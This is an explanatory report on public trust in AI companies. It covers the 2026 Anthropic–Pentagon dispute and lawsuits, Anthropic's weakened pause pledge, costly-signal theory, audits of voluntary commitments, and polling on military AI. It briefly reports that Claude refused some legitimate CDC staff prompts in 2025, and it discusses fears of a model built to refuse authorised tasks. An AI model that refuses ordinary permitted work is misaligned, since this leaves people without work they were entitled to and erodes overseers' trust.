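# Public trust in AI companies, and whether a safety-focused stance wins over software developers

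## AI companies, their usage limits and the 2026 Pentagon dispute

AI companies train and sell large AI models. The best known in the United States are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google, which makes Gemini; and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Competitors include Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, and Chinese firms such as DeepSeek. Outsiders have few ways to check how these companies train their models, how thoroughly they test them, or what they let customers do with them. People therefore judge the companies largely by reputation, and several companies have worked to earn a reputation for caution.

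Safety-focused positioning can include published policies, research, advertising or a refusal to sell a model for certain purposes. OpenAI promised in its Preparedness Framework of 2023 to test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, before releasing them. Google promised in its AI Principles of 2018 not to design AI for weapons, and withdrew the promise in February 2025. Anthropic sets usage limits, which forbid customers to use Claude in certain ways. In early 2026 it kept two of those limits against the wishes of the US Department of Defense (which now calls itself the Department of War, and is called the Pentagon here). The dispute that followed is the clearest test so far of how a cautious stance harms and helps an AI company.

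### Who judges the companies, and on what

There is no reason to expect the general public, software developers and AI specialists to react alike. The public mostly knows AI companies from free chatbots and the news. Developers, including serious hobbyists, may work with the models all day and build products on them, though an employer often picks the tool. AI specialists know much more about how the models behave, and those on the companies' own staff can put pressure on their employer by signing letters or resigning.

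Approving of a company's stance does not imply trusting the company or choosing its product. Somebody can be glad that Anthropic refused to help with mass surveillance without ever opening Claude. Trust requires more than approval, because it means being willing to rely on a company to act well where one cannot check. Believing that its model gives accurate answers is a separate matter. Product choice depends on price, quality and habit as well as on these attitudes. A poll about autonomous weapons measures approval of a stance and a jump in app downloads measures product choice, so neither measures trust.

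Pentagon officials judged Claude's quality, Anthropic's stance and the company's trustworthiness separately. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February 2026 that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". At the same meeting, he rejected Anthropic's stance and threatened to ban the company. His department later argued in court that it could not trust Anthropic, even though it wanted the product.

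### From the contract to the ban

Anthropic was already a defence supplier, according to facts that neither side disputed before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies started using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. The rules for military users were looser than those for ordinary customers, and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But they always forbade mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", which means weapons that select and attack targets with no human decision in between. Both limits were in place when the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google,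 OpenAI and xAI got contracts with the same ceiling that summer.

The dispute began in the autumn, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage limit and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to write an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. Over the winter Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged draft contract language by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks for the Pentagon. Amodei also made his case publicly in a long essay in January and an interview with the *New York Times* in February.

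Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He said that if Anthropic did not agree to all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. He might instead treat the company as essential to the military and invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel a company to supply what national security requires.

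Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

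The formal designation followed on 3 March. Anthropic received the letter on 4 March, and that same morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." But on 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told its branches to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, and the department cancelled its contracts with the company.

### What each side argued

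Anthropic had different reasons for each refusal. Its objection to weapons was mainly technical. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. He said publicly that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, and that Anthropic had offered to help with research to make them more dependable. This objection could lapse as models improve. On surveillance, the company argued that AI makes possible things that existing law "was not written to address", such as gathering more about Americans than the person using the tool had intended. It also opposed mass domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, an objection that better models would not resolve.

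In its 27 February *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, Anthropic said it supported every lawful national security use apart from these two. It later said that operational decisions belong to the military and that its exceptions concerned broad areas of use. Amodei had offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon's main argument, as Judge Rita Lin summarised it in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, was that the department, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations and of "corporate virtue-signaling". On this view, the law already limits what the armed forces may do, elected leaders answer for the rest, and a supplier that adds its own conditions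 is making a decision that voters never gave it. Someone can hold this view and still dislike autonomous weapons, since the disagreement with Anthropic is over whether existing law is a sufficient limit.

The other argument was about dependence. Michael wrote in a four-page memorandum of 2 March that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war. He added that the company had used the negotiations for its own public relations and had grown hostile in the press. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to the administration, made the case more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected that commanders face uncertainty when the maker of a tool they depend on reserves control over its lawful uses.

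The worry about dependence is weak if it means that Anthropic could switch Claude off mid-operation. The two limits were contract terms, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means, see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after the Pentagon deployed it. This meant the limits would have protected Americans only as far as the Pentagon chose to honour them. Michael had also written that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operations. He later traced this to a December 2025 meeting at which, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. The complaint is easy to understand if a commander had to make that call during a fight, but the court found no evidence that Anthropic sought any say beyond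 the usage limits.

The worry is stronger for the next model, because a company shapes a model's behavior during training, before the customer sees it. The government pointed to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where Claude refused some of the staff's prompts in 2025. The staff were using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but the episode shows that a model can refuse legitimate government work without anyone intending it. Anthropic responds that the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new model before approving it for use.

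OpenAI said its contract allowed the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes but ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the direction of autonomous weapons. It said these limits drew on existing law and Pentagon policy, and that it would run technical safeguards itself. If so, Anthropic could perhaps have secured the limits it wanted while accepting the Pentagon's wording. Amodei disagreed in a message to staff on 27 February, which leaked on 4 March, calling the safeguards "safety theater" and much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon had said about them "straight up lies". He then apologised for the message, which he said he had written within hours of the day's announcements. The two companies named nearly the same forbidden uses but disagreed on whether limits based on current law offer much protection when the concern is that the law has gaps. OpenAI revised its contract soon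 afterwards.

### The lawsuits

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws. Challenges to these designations go to different courts, so the company filed two suits on 9 March. The San Francisco case challenged the designation under a 2010 procurement law, along with Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's order to contractors. The Washington case, before the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, challenged the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

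In San Francisco, Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, which the government appealed, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it "cannot trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models", because of the company's criticism and its conduct in the press. Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand, and had applied the 2010 law beyond its meaning. She thought real fear was hard to reconcile with the government's own behaviour, such as Michael's friendly email of 4 March and officials' discussions about how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, the company's new model for cybersecurity. Her ruling was about the penalties, and she said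 plainly that the Pentagon may still choose whatever vendor it likes.

The Washington case went the other way. On 8 April the court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against interference with military procurement during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September a three-judge panel upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority rejected the claim of retaliation that Lin had accepted a month before, and took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models" shutting down and causing operations to fail. The stronger part of the Pentagon's case is its worry about the next model. Judge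 Gregory Katsas accepted that worry, writing that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it performing authorised tasks (quoted in Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

The wording of the laws may explain part of the split. The 2010 law concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the definition. The 2018 law uses the phrase "any person", which is much easier to meet. But the wording doesn't explain why the two courts also disagreed about whether the government was punishing Anthropic for its views.

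On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company warned that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even with no evidence of hostility or bad motive. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. The prediction rests on only three major cases since 2018, in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

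As of early December 2026, the designation under the 2018 law stands, and the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. Lin's judgment struck down the other designation and blocks the government-wide ban and the order that would have barred military contractors from any dealings with Anthropic. Anthropic says the dispute has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

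## How a safety claim becomes believable, or fails to

The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret clearance, and later told a court that it could not trust the company. Most people have far less information and must judge a company by its promises, its visible conduct and what other people report.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. The model concerns individuals at work, such as an employee deciding whether to admit a mistake to a manager, but its three grounds for trust (ability, benevolence and integrity) carry over fairly well to the public's trust in a company.

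Ability means competence at a particular task. A software developer who has seen Claude or ChatGPT fix a hard bug has learned that the company makes good coding tools. That is little evidence that the company can predict how its next model will behave, or stop anyone from stealing it.

Benevolence is the belief that the other party wants to do good to the person trusting it, "aside from an egocentric profit motive". This is the hardest of the three for an AI company to show, because a reputation for caution can be good for business. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and that customers and the media sometimes respond in the same way. Caution that attracts staff and customers may still be sincere, but an outsider can't tell whether it is from the caution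 alone.

Integrity means keeping to principles that the person trusting finds acceptable. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic stuck to its two usage limits under heavy pressure, which someone who shares its view of mass surveillance can count as integrity. Hegseth saw the same firmness but rejected the principle behind it, that a supplier may restrict lawful military uses. The same act could therefore raise trust in one audience and lower it in another, even if both understood the facts correctly.

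Trust is also more than being able to predict someone. Mayer and colleagues gave the example of a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. Employees know what will happen, so they keep quiet. An AI company that always takes the biggest contract would be just as predictable. They also argued that people differ in how readily they trust anyone, so a poll about AI companies partly measures how trusting its respondents are.

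"An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust" (1995) proposes that integrity matters most early in a relationship, because people can learn about it from third parties, while signs of goodwill towards them take longer to appear. Most people never get past that early stage with an AI company. They have no private dealings in which the company could give something up for their benefit, so they have to rely mainly on whether its conduct matches its words.

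### When an act is worth more than a statement

A company's statements about safety are weak evidence of its sincerity, because an insincere company would say the same things. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a "global coordination mechanism" that could slow or pause AI development. "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down," Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. He may be wrong about Anthropic's motives, but the proposal gave him little reason to change his mind, because supporting a pause that binds everyone requires almost nothing of a company until everyone agrees to it.

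The economist Michael Spence worked out in 1973 when an act can succeed where words fail. His example was hiring. An employer cannot see how productive an applicant will be, but a degree can be informative even if the course taught nothing useful, provided that productive people find it easier to earn one. The same reasoning applies in international politics. Sanctions hurt the country that imposes them, so, as Game Theory 101's *Costly Signaling* explains, only a government that cares about the issue will pay the price. An act of this kind is called a costly signal. It separates sincere companies from insincere ones when:

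cost to the sincere < reward for being believed < cost to the insincere

As a hypothetical example, suppose a cautious act costs a sincere company $50 million and an insincere one $200 million, and being believed brings in $100 million of extra business. The sincere company would gain $50 million overall and the insincere one would lose $100 million, so only the sincere company acts. Anyone who sees the act can therefore infer that the company is sincere.

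If the reward rises to $300 million, the sincere company gains $250 million and the insincere one gains $100 million. Both act, so acting no longer shows which company is sincere. If the reward is only $30 million, neither acts, and their inaction does not prove bad faith.

The same act can cost a sincere company less than an insincere one. Suppose each gives up a contract worth $200 million. The sincere company does not want its model used as the contract requires and would have paid $150 million to avoid it, so its net loss is $50 million. The insincere company has no such preference and loses the full $200 million. A cautious act reveals less about a company's sincerity when the public rewards caution more generously, because the reward can then cover the insincere company's loss too.

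Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the theory to AI in a 2023 brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They described four kinds of costly signal. A company can tie its hands by making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. It can sink costs at the outset, for example by building expensive testing facilities. It can take on instalment costs, which continue into the future, for example by letting others regularly verify its conduct. Or it can accept reducible costs, which it incurs up front but may later recover, as with research into models whose workings are easier to understand.

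Unlike Spence's student, who pays for a degree before the employer sees it, a company that ties its hands by making a promise may lose nothing at the time. It loses something later only if it breaks the promise, somebody notices, and enough people care.

Researchers have found it hard to measure how much any of this changes minds, because the effect of a costly signal is almost always mixed up with other influences (Quek, 2016, *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*). The record of AI companies is therefore better evidence of whether they kept their promises than of how many people believed those promises.

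### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the models from theft, and report publicly on what the models could do. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The White House set up no system for checking whether the companies kept their commitments.

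Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to check from the outside whether 16 companies had kept their commitments. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats, and looked for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company on every indicator, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

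OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80.0%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed less than six months before the cut-off. The average across all 16 companies was 53.3%. Since all of them had signed, a signature alone was a poor guide to what a company would later document. The date of signing was a better guide, as the first seven averaged 69.0% and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 44.6%.

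OpenAI met 25 indicators, Anthropic 24 and Google 23. The order of these top three means very little, because the totals are close and the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of all the scores. On this measure, Anthropic's safety-focused positioning did not set it apart from its two main rivals.

The scores also measure disclosure as much as conduct. A zero could mean that a company had broken its promise, or that it had kept the promise and published nothing about it, and for most of the commitments the companies had never agreed to publish anything. This matters most for the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Eleven companies scored zero there, but a company may have good reason not to describe its defences to potential thieves. (The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure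 is possible with eleven zeros and a top score of 66.7%.)

Some of the scoring was generous. Companies that made no audio or image models got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images. Meta got credit for protecting children through its work with two charities, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. Wang and colleagues concluded that future commitments should be specific, suited to the company making them, and verifiable by the public.

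The next White House agreement only partly followed that advice. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page accord that President Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the companies are to set up "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and supervision by an independent board. The evaluators could supply the checking that was missing in 2023. But the accord leaves the companies to police themselves, and Amodei called it only "a start".

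### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic had made a more demanding promise, of the kind signalling theorists call tying one's hands. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, the company would need stricter protections before going further if a model gained certain abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons. According to the original text, as quoted by PC Gamer, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind.

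Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026, the day Amodei met Hegseth. It held firm on the usage limits the two men were arguing about, which are separate from that policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, describes what changed. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. It also stopped promising that it would, on its own, maintain security strong enough to keep state-backed attackers from stealing its models, and made that a recommendation for the whole industry.

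Anthropic did not lower its existing safeguards. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also retains two narrower promises to delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those able to double the pace of AI progress. One applies if Anthropic clearly leads the field in building such a model, and the other if every competitor with such a model has shown strong safety measures. Anthropic itself decides whether either condition holds.

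Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the revision. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved slowly on safety, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the safeguards needed for more powerful models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

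These rested on Anthropic's argument that if a careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Competitors existed in 2023 too, but the company says it had hoped governments would see the danger and help coordinate safeguards by the time the hardest requirements applied, and that they had not.

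Anthropic withdrew the pledge before reaching the levels at which the hardest requirements would have applied, and the policy had long contained an escape clause. By the second version, this clause let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same danger level without equivalent protections. Even so, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Williams and Freund were more forgiving, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause, but they noted that the company had let people think the pledge was binding without correcting them. That criticism is fair, because Anthropic's reputation benefited from people believing a conditional promise was firm.

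Still, there is a case for the revision. A promise that a company will not keep is worse than an honest account of its limits, and the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger a costly pause. But Williams and Freund also saw that the change gave up a credible signal. An actual pause would have shown that the company thought the danger serious, and a report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies releasing the model anyway would not have the same effect. A board member, quoted by Semafor, contrasted the new approach with "tying [ourselves] to the mast", as Odysseus did because he knew he would want to change his mind.

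In place of the pledge, Anthropic promised to publish risk reports every three to six months and a list of safety goals. It calls the goals nonbinding, but they are specific enough to check. One was to build an internal system that finds ways around its safeguards at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that goal as completed in October 2026, almost three months early, though Anthropic made that assessment itself. The February policy required an outside review of a risk report only if the report covered a highly capable model and left out important information, and Anthropic would decide whether both conditions were met. In April Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who appoint some of its directors, the power to request a review and to approve the reviewers.

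The retreat did hurt Anthropic's reputation. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and a group of well-known figures published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accused Anthropic of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". "Quietly" is unfair to the February revision, which Anthropic announced and explained at length. The signatories include Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants AI development halted; Guillaume Verdon, who wants it to go faster; and a co-founder of xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors. The list shows that people with different views and interests distrust the company, but it can't show how common that distrust is, because the signatories chose to sign.

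The revision did not put investors off. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the share sale raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Investors may have cared mostly about revenue and growth, so the sale does not prove that they approved of the revision. But it suggests that a company can withdraw a prominent safety promise without investors penalizing it much, which makes the next such promise less informative.

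### What a lost contract proves

Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, who write about technology and democracy, were skeptical of Anthropic's refusal even though it lost the company a customer, which looks like better evidence than a promise. In *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026), published on 3 March, they called Amodei's stance admirable but "primarily posturing". They argued that the leading models perform about equally well, so a company's brand matters a great deal, and being known as the moral AI provider is "quite possibly worth the cost of the lost contracts". This is the $300 million case from the worked example, in which imitation pays. They added that Anthropic knew what it was getting into when it agreed to work with the Pentagon and when it partnered with the surveillance company Palantir in 2024.

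Anthropic's defence work is weak evidence that it was insincere about the two limits. It had never objected to military customers in general, and both limits were in its terms well before the dispute became public. A company interested only in publicity would have had less reason to insist on those terms when few people were watching. By refusing, Anthropic also risked losing more than one contract, because Hegseth had already threatened to cut it off from the department and its partners, while any gain in reputation was uncertain. But Amodei argued his case in the press during the negotiations, as a company hoping for public credit would do.

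A lost contract can be evidence without being proof. Suppose an observer starts out thinking it equally likely that Anthropic is sincere or insincere. The observer guesses that a sincere company would refuse the Pentagon's terms 80% of the time, and that an insincere one hoping for good publicity would refuse 40% of the time. After seeing the refusal, the observer should put the chance of sincerity at two in three:

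(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.67

These figures are invented too, and Sanders and Schneier would presumably put the second one closer to 80%. If the two were equal, the refusal would not be evidence either way. But a company with no real objection seems unlikely to have been just as willing to take the risk, so the refusal should count as some evidence that Anthropic cares about surveillance and autonomous weapons. It is little evidence of whether the company would stop training a dangerous model.

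Anthropic came closer to passing that test on 30 November 2026, when it announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well a model follows human intentions and values). It was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work. A delay should hurt a company in a race, but *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened, a gain of roughly $100 billion at the valuation set eleven days earlier. The rise may have had other causes. How much a pause reveals about a company's sincerity also depends on the reward the company expected, and Anthropic could not have been certain that investors would respond this way. Still, if investors reliably reward pauses, insincere companies will learn to announce them.

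Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had raised a related objection to earlier slowdowns. He told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than the case-by-case slowdowns companies had made so far. Verification also makes a sincere safety stance harder to imitate. A company that lets independent evaluators work inside it, as Anthropic has begun to do, risks its reputation if they find that it has misled people. The more valuable that reputation is, the more an insincere company risks by letting evaluators in, provided they are free to publish their findings. Inspection also reduces how much the public has to take on trust.

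Sanders and Schneier prefer to rely on the law, and their argument holds even if Anthropic was entirely sincere. OpenAI stepped in within hours of the ban, and the Pentagon had already deployed dozens of open-weight models, so one company's refusal could not keep AI out of surveillance or weapons for long. If the public finds those uses unacceptable, they argued, it needs laws that restrict what the military may do and give stronger protection to suppliers that refuse.

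## Public opinion on limits to military use of AI

Sanders and Schneier's case for new laws depends on the public finding mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons unacceptable. Most Americans object to both when pollsters describe them in plain terms. They are much more divided on whether an AI company should be the one to forbid them, the question Anthropic and the Pentagon were fighting over.

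### Polls on the dispute

*Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), by the polling firm Change Research, reports an online survey of 1,541 registered voters taken from 8 to 12 March 2026, days after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The firm asked what should happen when an AI company does not want the military to use its software for certain purposes. Of the voters surveyed, 42% thought the company should have the right to decide, whatever the military wants. Another 23% wanted the two sides to work out a compromise, and 17% thought the military should be able to use any important American technology whether or not the company agrees. Women were more likely than men to let the company decide (48% to 36%).

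Change Research also asked about the actual dispute, telling voters that Anthropic's rules limit military uses of its technology to prevent misuse and that Hegseth says AI companies have a duty to support national defence without conditions. This time 47% sided with Anthropic, 31% sided with Hegseth and 21% were not sure. Democrats sided with Anthropic by 78% to 4% and independents by 60% to 17%, but Republicans sided with Hegseth by 62% to 14%. Voters from military families leaned towards Anthropic, 44% to 35%. The Republican figures contradict Change Research's statement that support for Anthropic's position "holds across party lines, though the degree varies".

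Support for the military's side rose from 17% on the first question to 31% on the second, while support for the company's side rose only five points. The second question removed the compromise option and added Hegseth's name and the words "national defense". Change Research did not test these changes separately, so its poll can't show how much each one mattered.

Two other pollsters offered a similar choice. Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, on 25 February, two days before Hegseth's deadline. In its *Flash Survey* (2026), 53% said companies should be allowed to restrict how their AI is used, and 29% said they should have to give the military full access. *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit how US* (2026) reports a YouGov poll for the *Economist* from 6 to 9 March, in which 44% backed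 the companies and 25% backed the military. In the table below, the first figure in each pair is the percentage who sided with the company.

| Pollster | Choice offered | Everyone | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult | Companies may ban uses such as domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, or must give the military full access to ensure national security | 53–29 | 58% for companies | 43% for companies |
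| YouGov | Companies may restrict how the military uses their tools, or the military may use them any way it wants | 44–25 | 64–10 | 24–47 |
| Change Research | Anthropic, whose rules aim to prevent misuse, or Hegseth, who says companies must support national defence without conditions | 47–31 | 78–4 | 14–62 |

Support for Anthropic's side was highest when the question named domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic had similarly described the dispute as being about a narrow set of cases in which AI can "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values". Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted by DW, said the military had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he pointed out is illegal, or for weapons that operate without human involvement. He objected instead to a company dictating terms.

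These three polls differ in date, sample and pollster as well as wording, so the comparison is rough. Demand Progress' *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin's Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026) provides a cleaner one, from a poll of 1,251 likely voters conducted from 6 to 8 March. In that poll, 53% said the government should not be able to compel AI companies to give it unrestricted access for military operations, and 66% said the same about access for analysing citizens' personal data. The same people answered both questions, so the 13-point difference reflects the purpose of the access rather than the sample.

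None of these choices, as the pollsters report them, included the word "lawful". The Pentagon had demanded all lawful uses, and "any way it wants" or "unrestricted access" sounds broader. A fairer wording would probably have won the Pentagon some support. But some voters also lacked facts that favoured Anthropic. One Republican-leaning complaint in the Change Research poll was that a company can't take $200 million and then say how the government may use its technology, though both limits had been in Anthropic's terms from the start.

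Poll results also depend on the answers offered. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), Morning Consult asked 2,200 adults what the government should do if a company refuses to allow domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Of those polled, 41% said it should negotiate limits or safeguards, 12% said it should require the company to allow the uses, 16% said it should ban the company from doing business in the country, and 31% were not sure. The poll did not offer accepting the refusal or buying from another company as answers. The 41% could therefore include both people who wanted to keep Anthropic's limits and people who wanted to negotiate them away.

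Some of the poll sponsors had taken a side, and their press releases need checking against the poll results. Americans for Responsible Innovation is an advocacy group whose president had signed a letter asking Congress to investigate Anthropic's designation. Its release, *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (Rocco, 2026), is right about weapons. On surveillance, 76% said they were concerned, but only 57% supported limits on the government's use of AI surveillance tools. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reported that Americans considered penalising Anthropic to be government overreach by 50% to 35%, but those figures cover only people who had heard of the dispute. Among all adults, the split was 47% to 29%.

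In late February, 56% of respondents told Morning Consult that they had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about the dispute, and only 12% had heard a lot. When people learn about a dispute from a pollster, their answers are likely to depend heavily on how the pollster describes it.

### Objecting to a use and backing a company

In Morning Consult's February survey, support for limits was lower when the questions concerned companies' role in setting them. 81% of both Republicans and Democrats said that a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. Fewer, 65% of Republicans and 73% of Democrats, said that technology companies have a responsibility to set limits on their products even if the government disagrees. Only 43% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats said that AI companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as surveillance and autonomous weapons.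 Between those last two questions, support dropped 22 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats, though ITIF called the Democratic figure "largely steady".

A person can want a human to approve every lethal strike and still think Anthropic has no right to insist on it. Several Trump voters in the Change Research poll reasoned this way. One compared Anthropic to a fork maker that forbids customers to use its forks right-handed. Other respondents rejected all the poll's answers and wanted Congress to set the rules.

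Opinion on surveillance depends on who is being watched. Americans for Responsible Innovation found that 62% opposed the government using AI to "continuously track and analyze" the communications and movements of American citizens, while 24% were in favour. But in Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,397 adults, 45% favoured the military using AI "in surveillance for security purposes" and 44% opposed it. Quinnipiac called random telephone numbers, which gives some protection against the selection bias of online panels, but the wording is the more obvious reason for the difference. "Security purposes" suggests foreign enemies, and the question did not mention Americans.

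Quinnipiac also found that 51% opposed the military using AI to select targets, while 36% supported it. This question covers more than Anthropic's limit on weapons does, because a human could still decide whether to fire at a target that AI had picked.

### Earlier experiments with framing

The political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed Americans in 2013, after Human Rights Watch claimed that the public was revolted by "killer robots", and found that a majority opposed such weapons. *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter 2013) reported that military personnel, veterans and their families were more strongly opposed than the general public, with active-duty troops the most opposed. That makes the 2026 figures for military families less surprising, though voters in 2026 were choosing between Anthropic and Hegseth rather than judging a weapon.

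Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, suspected that the opposition was less firm than it looked. In a 2015 online experiment, reported in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (Horowitz, 2016), he gave groups of Americans different descriptions of autonomous weapons. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), 41% supported the weapons when they were described as offensive and no more effective than the alternatives. Support reached 61% when they were described as protecting American soldiers and working better than the alternatives. Both purpose and effectiveness changed between those descriptions, so the 20-point difference can't be attributed to either one alone. Support also rose when people read that other countries or violent groups were developing such weapons.

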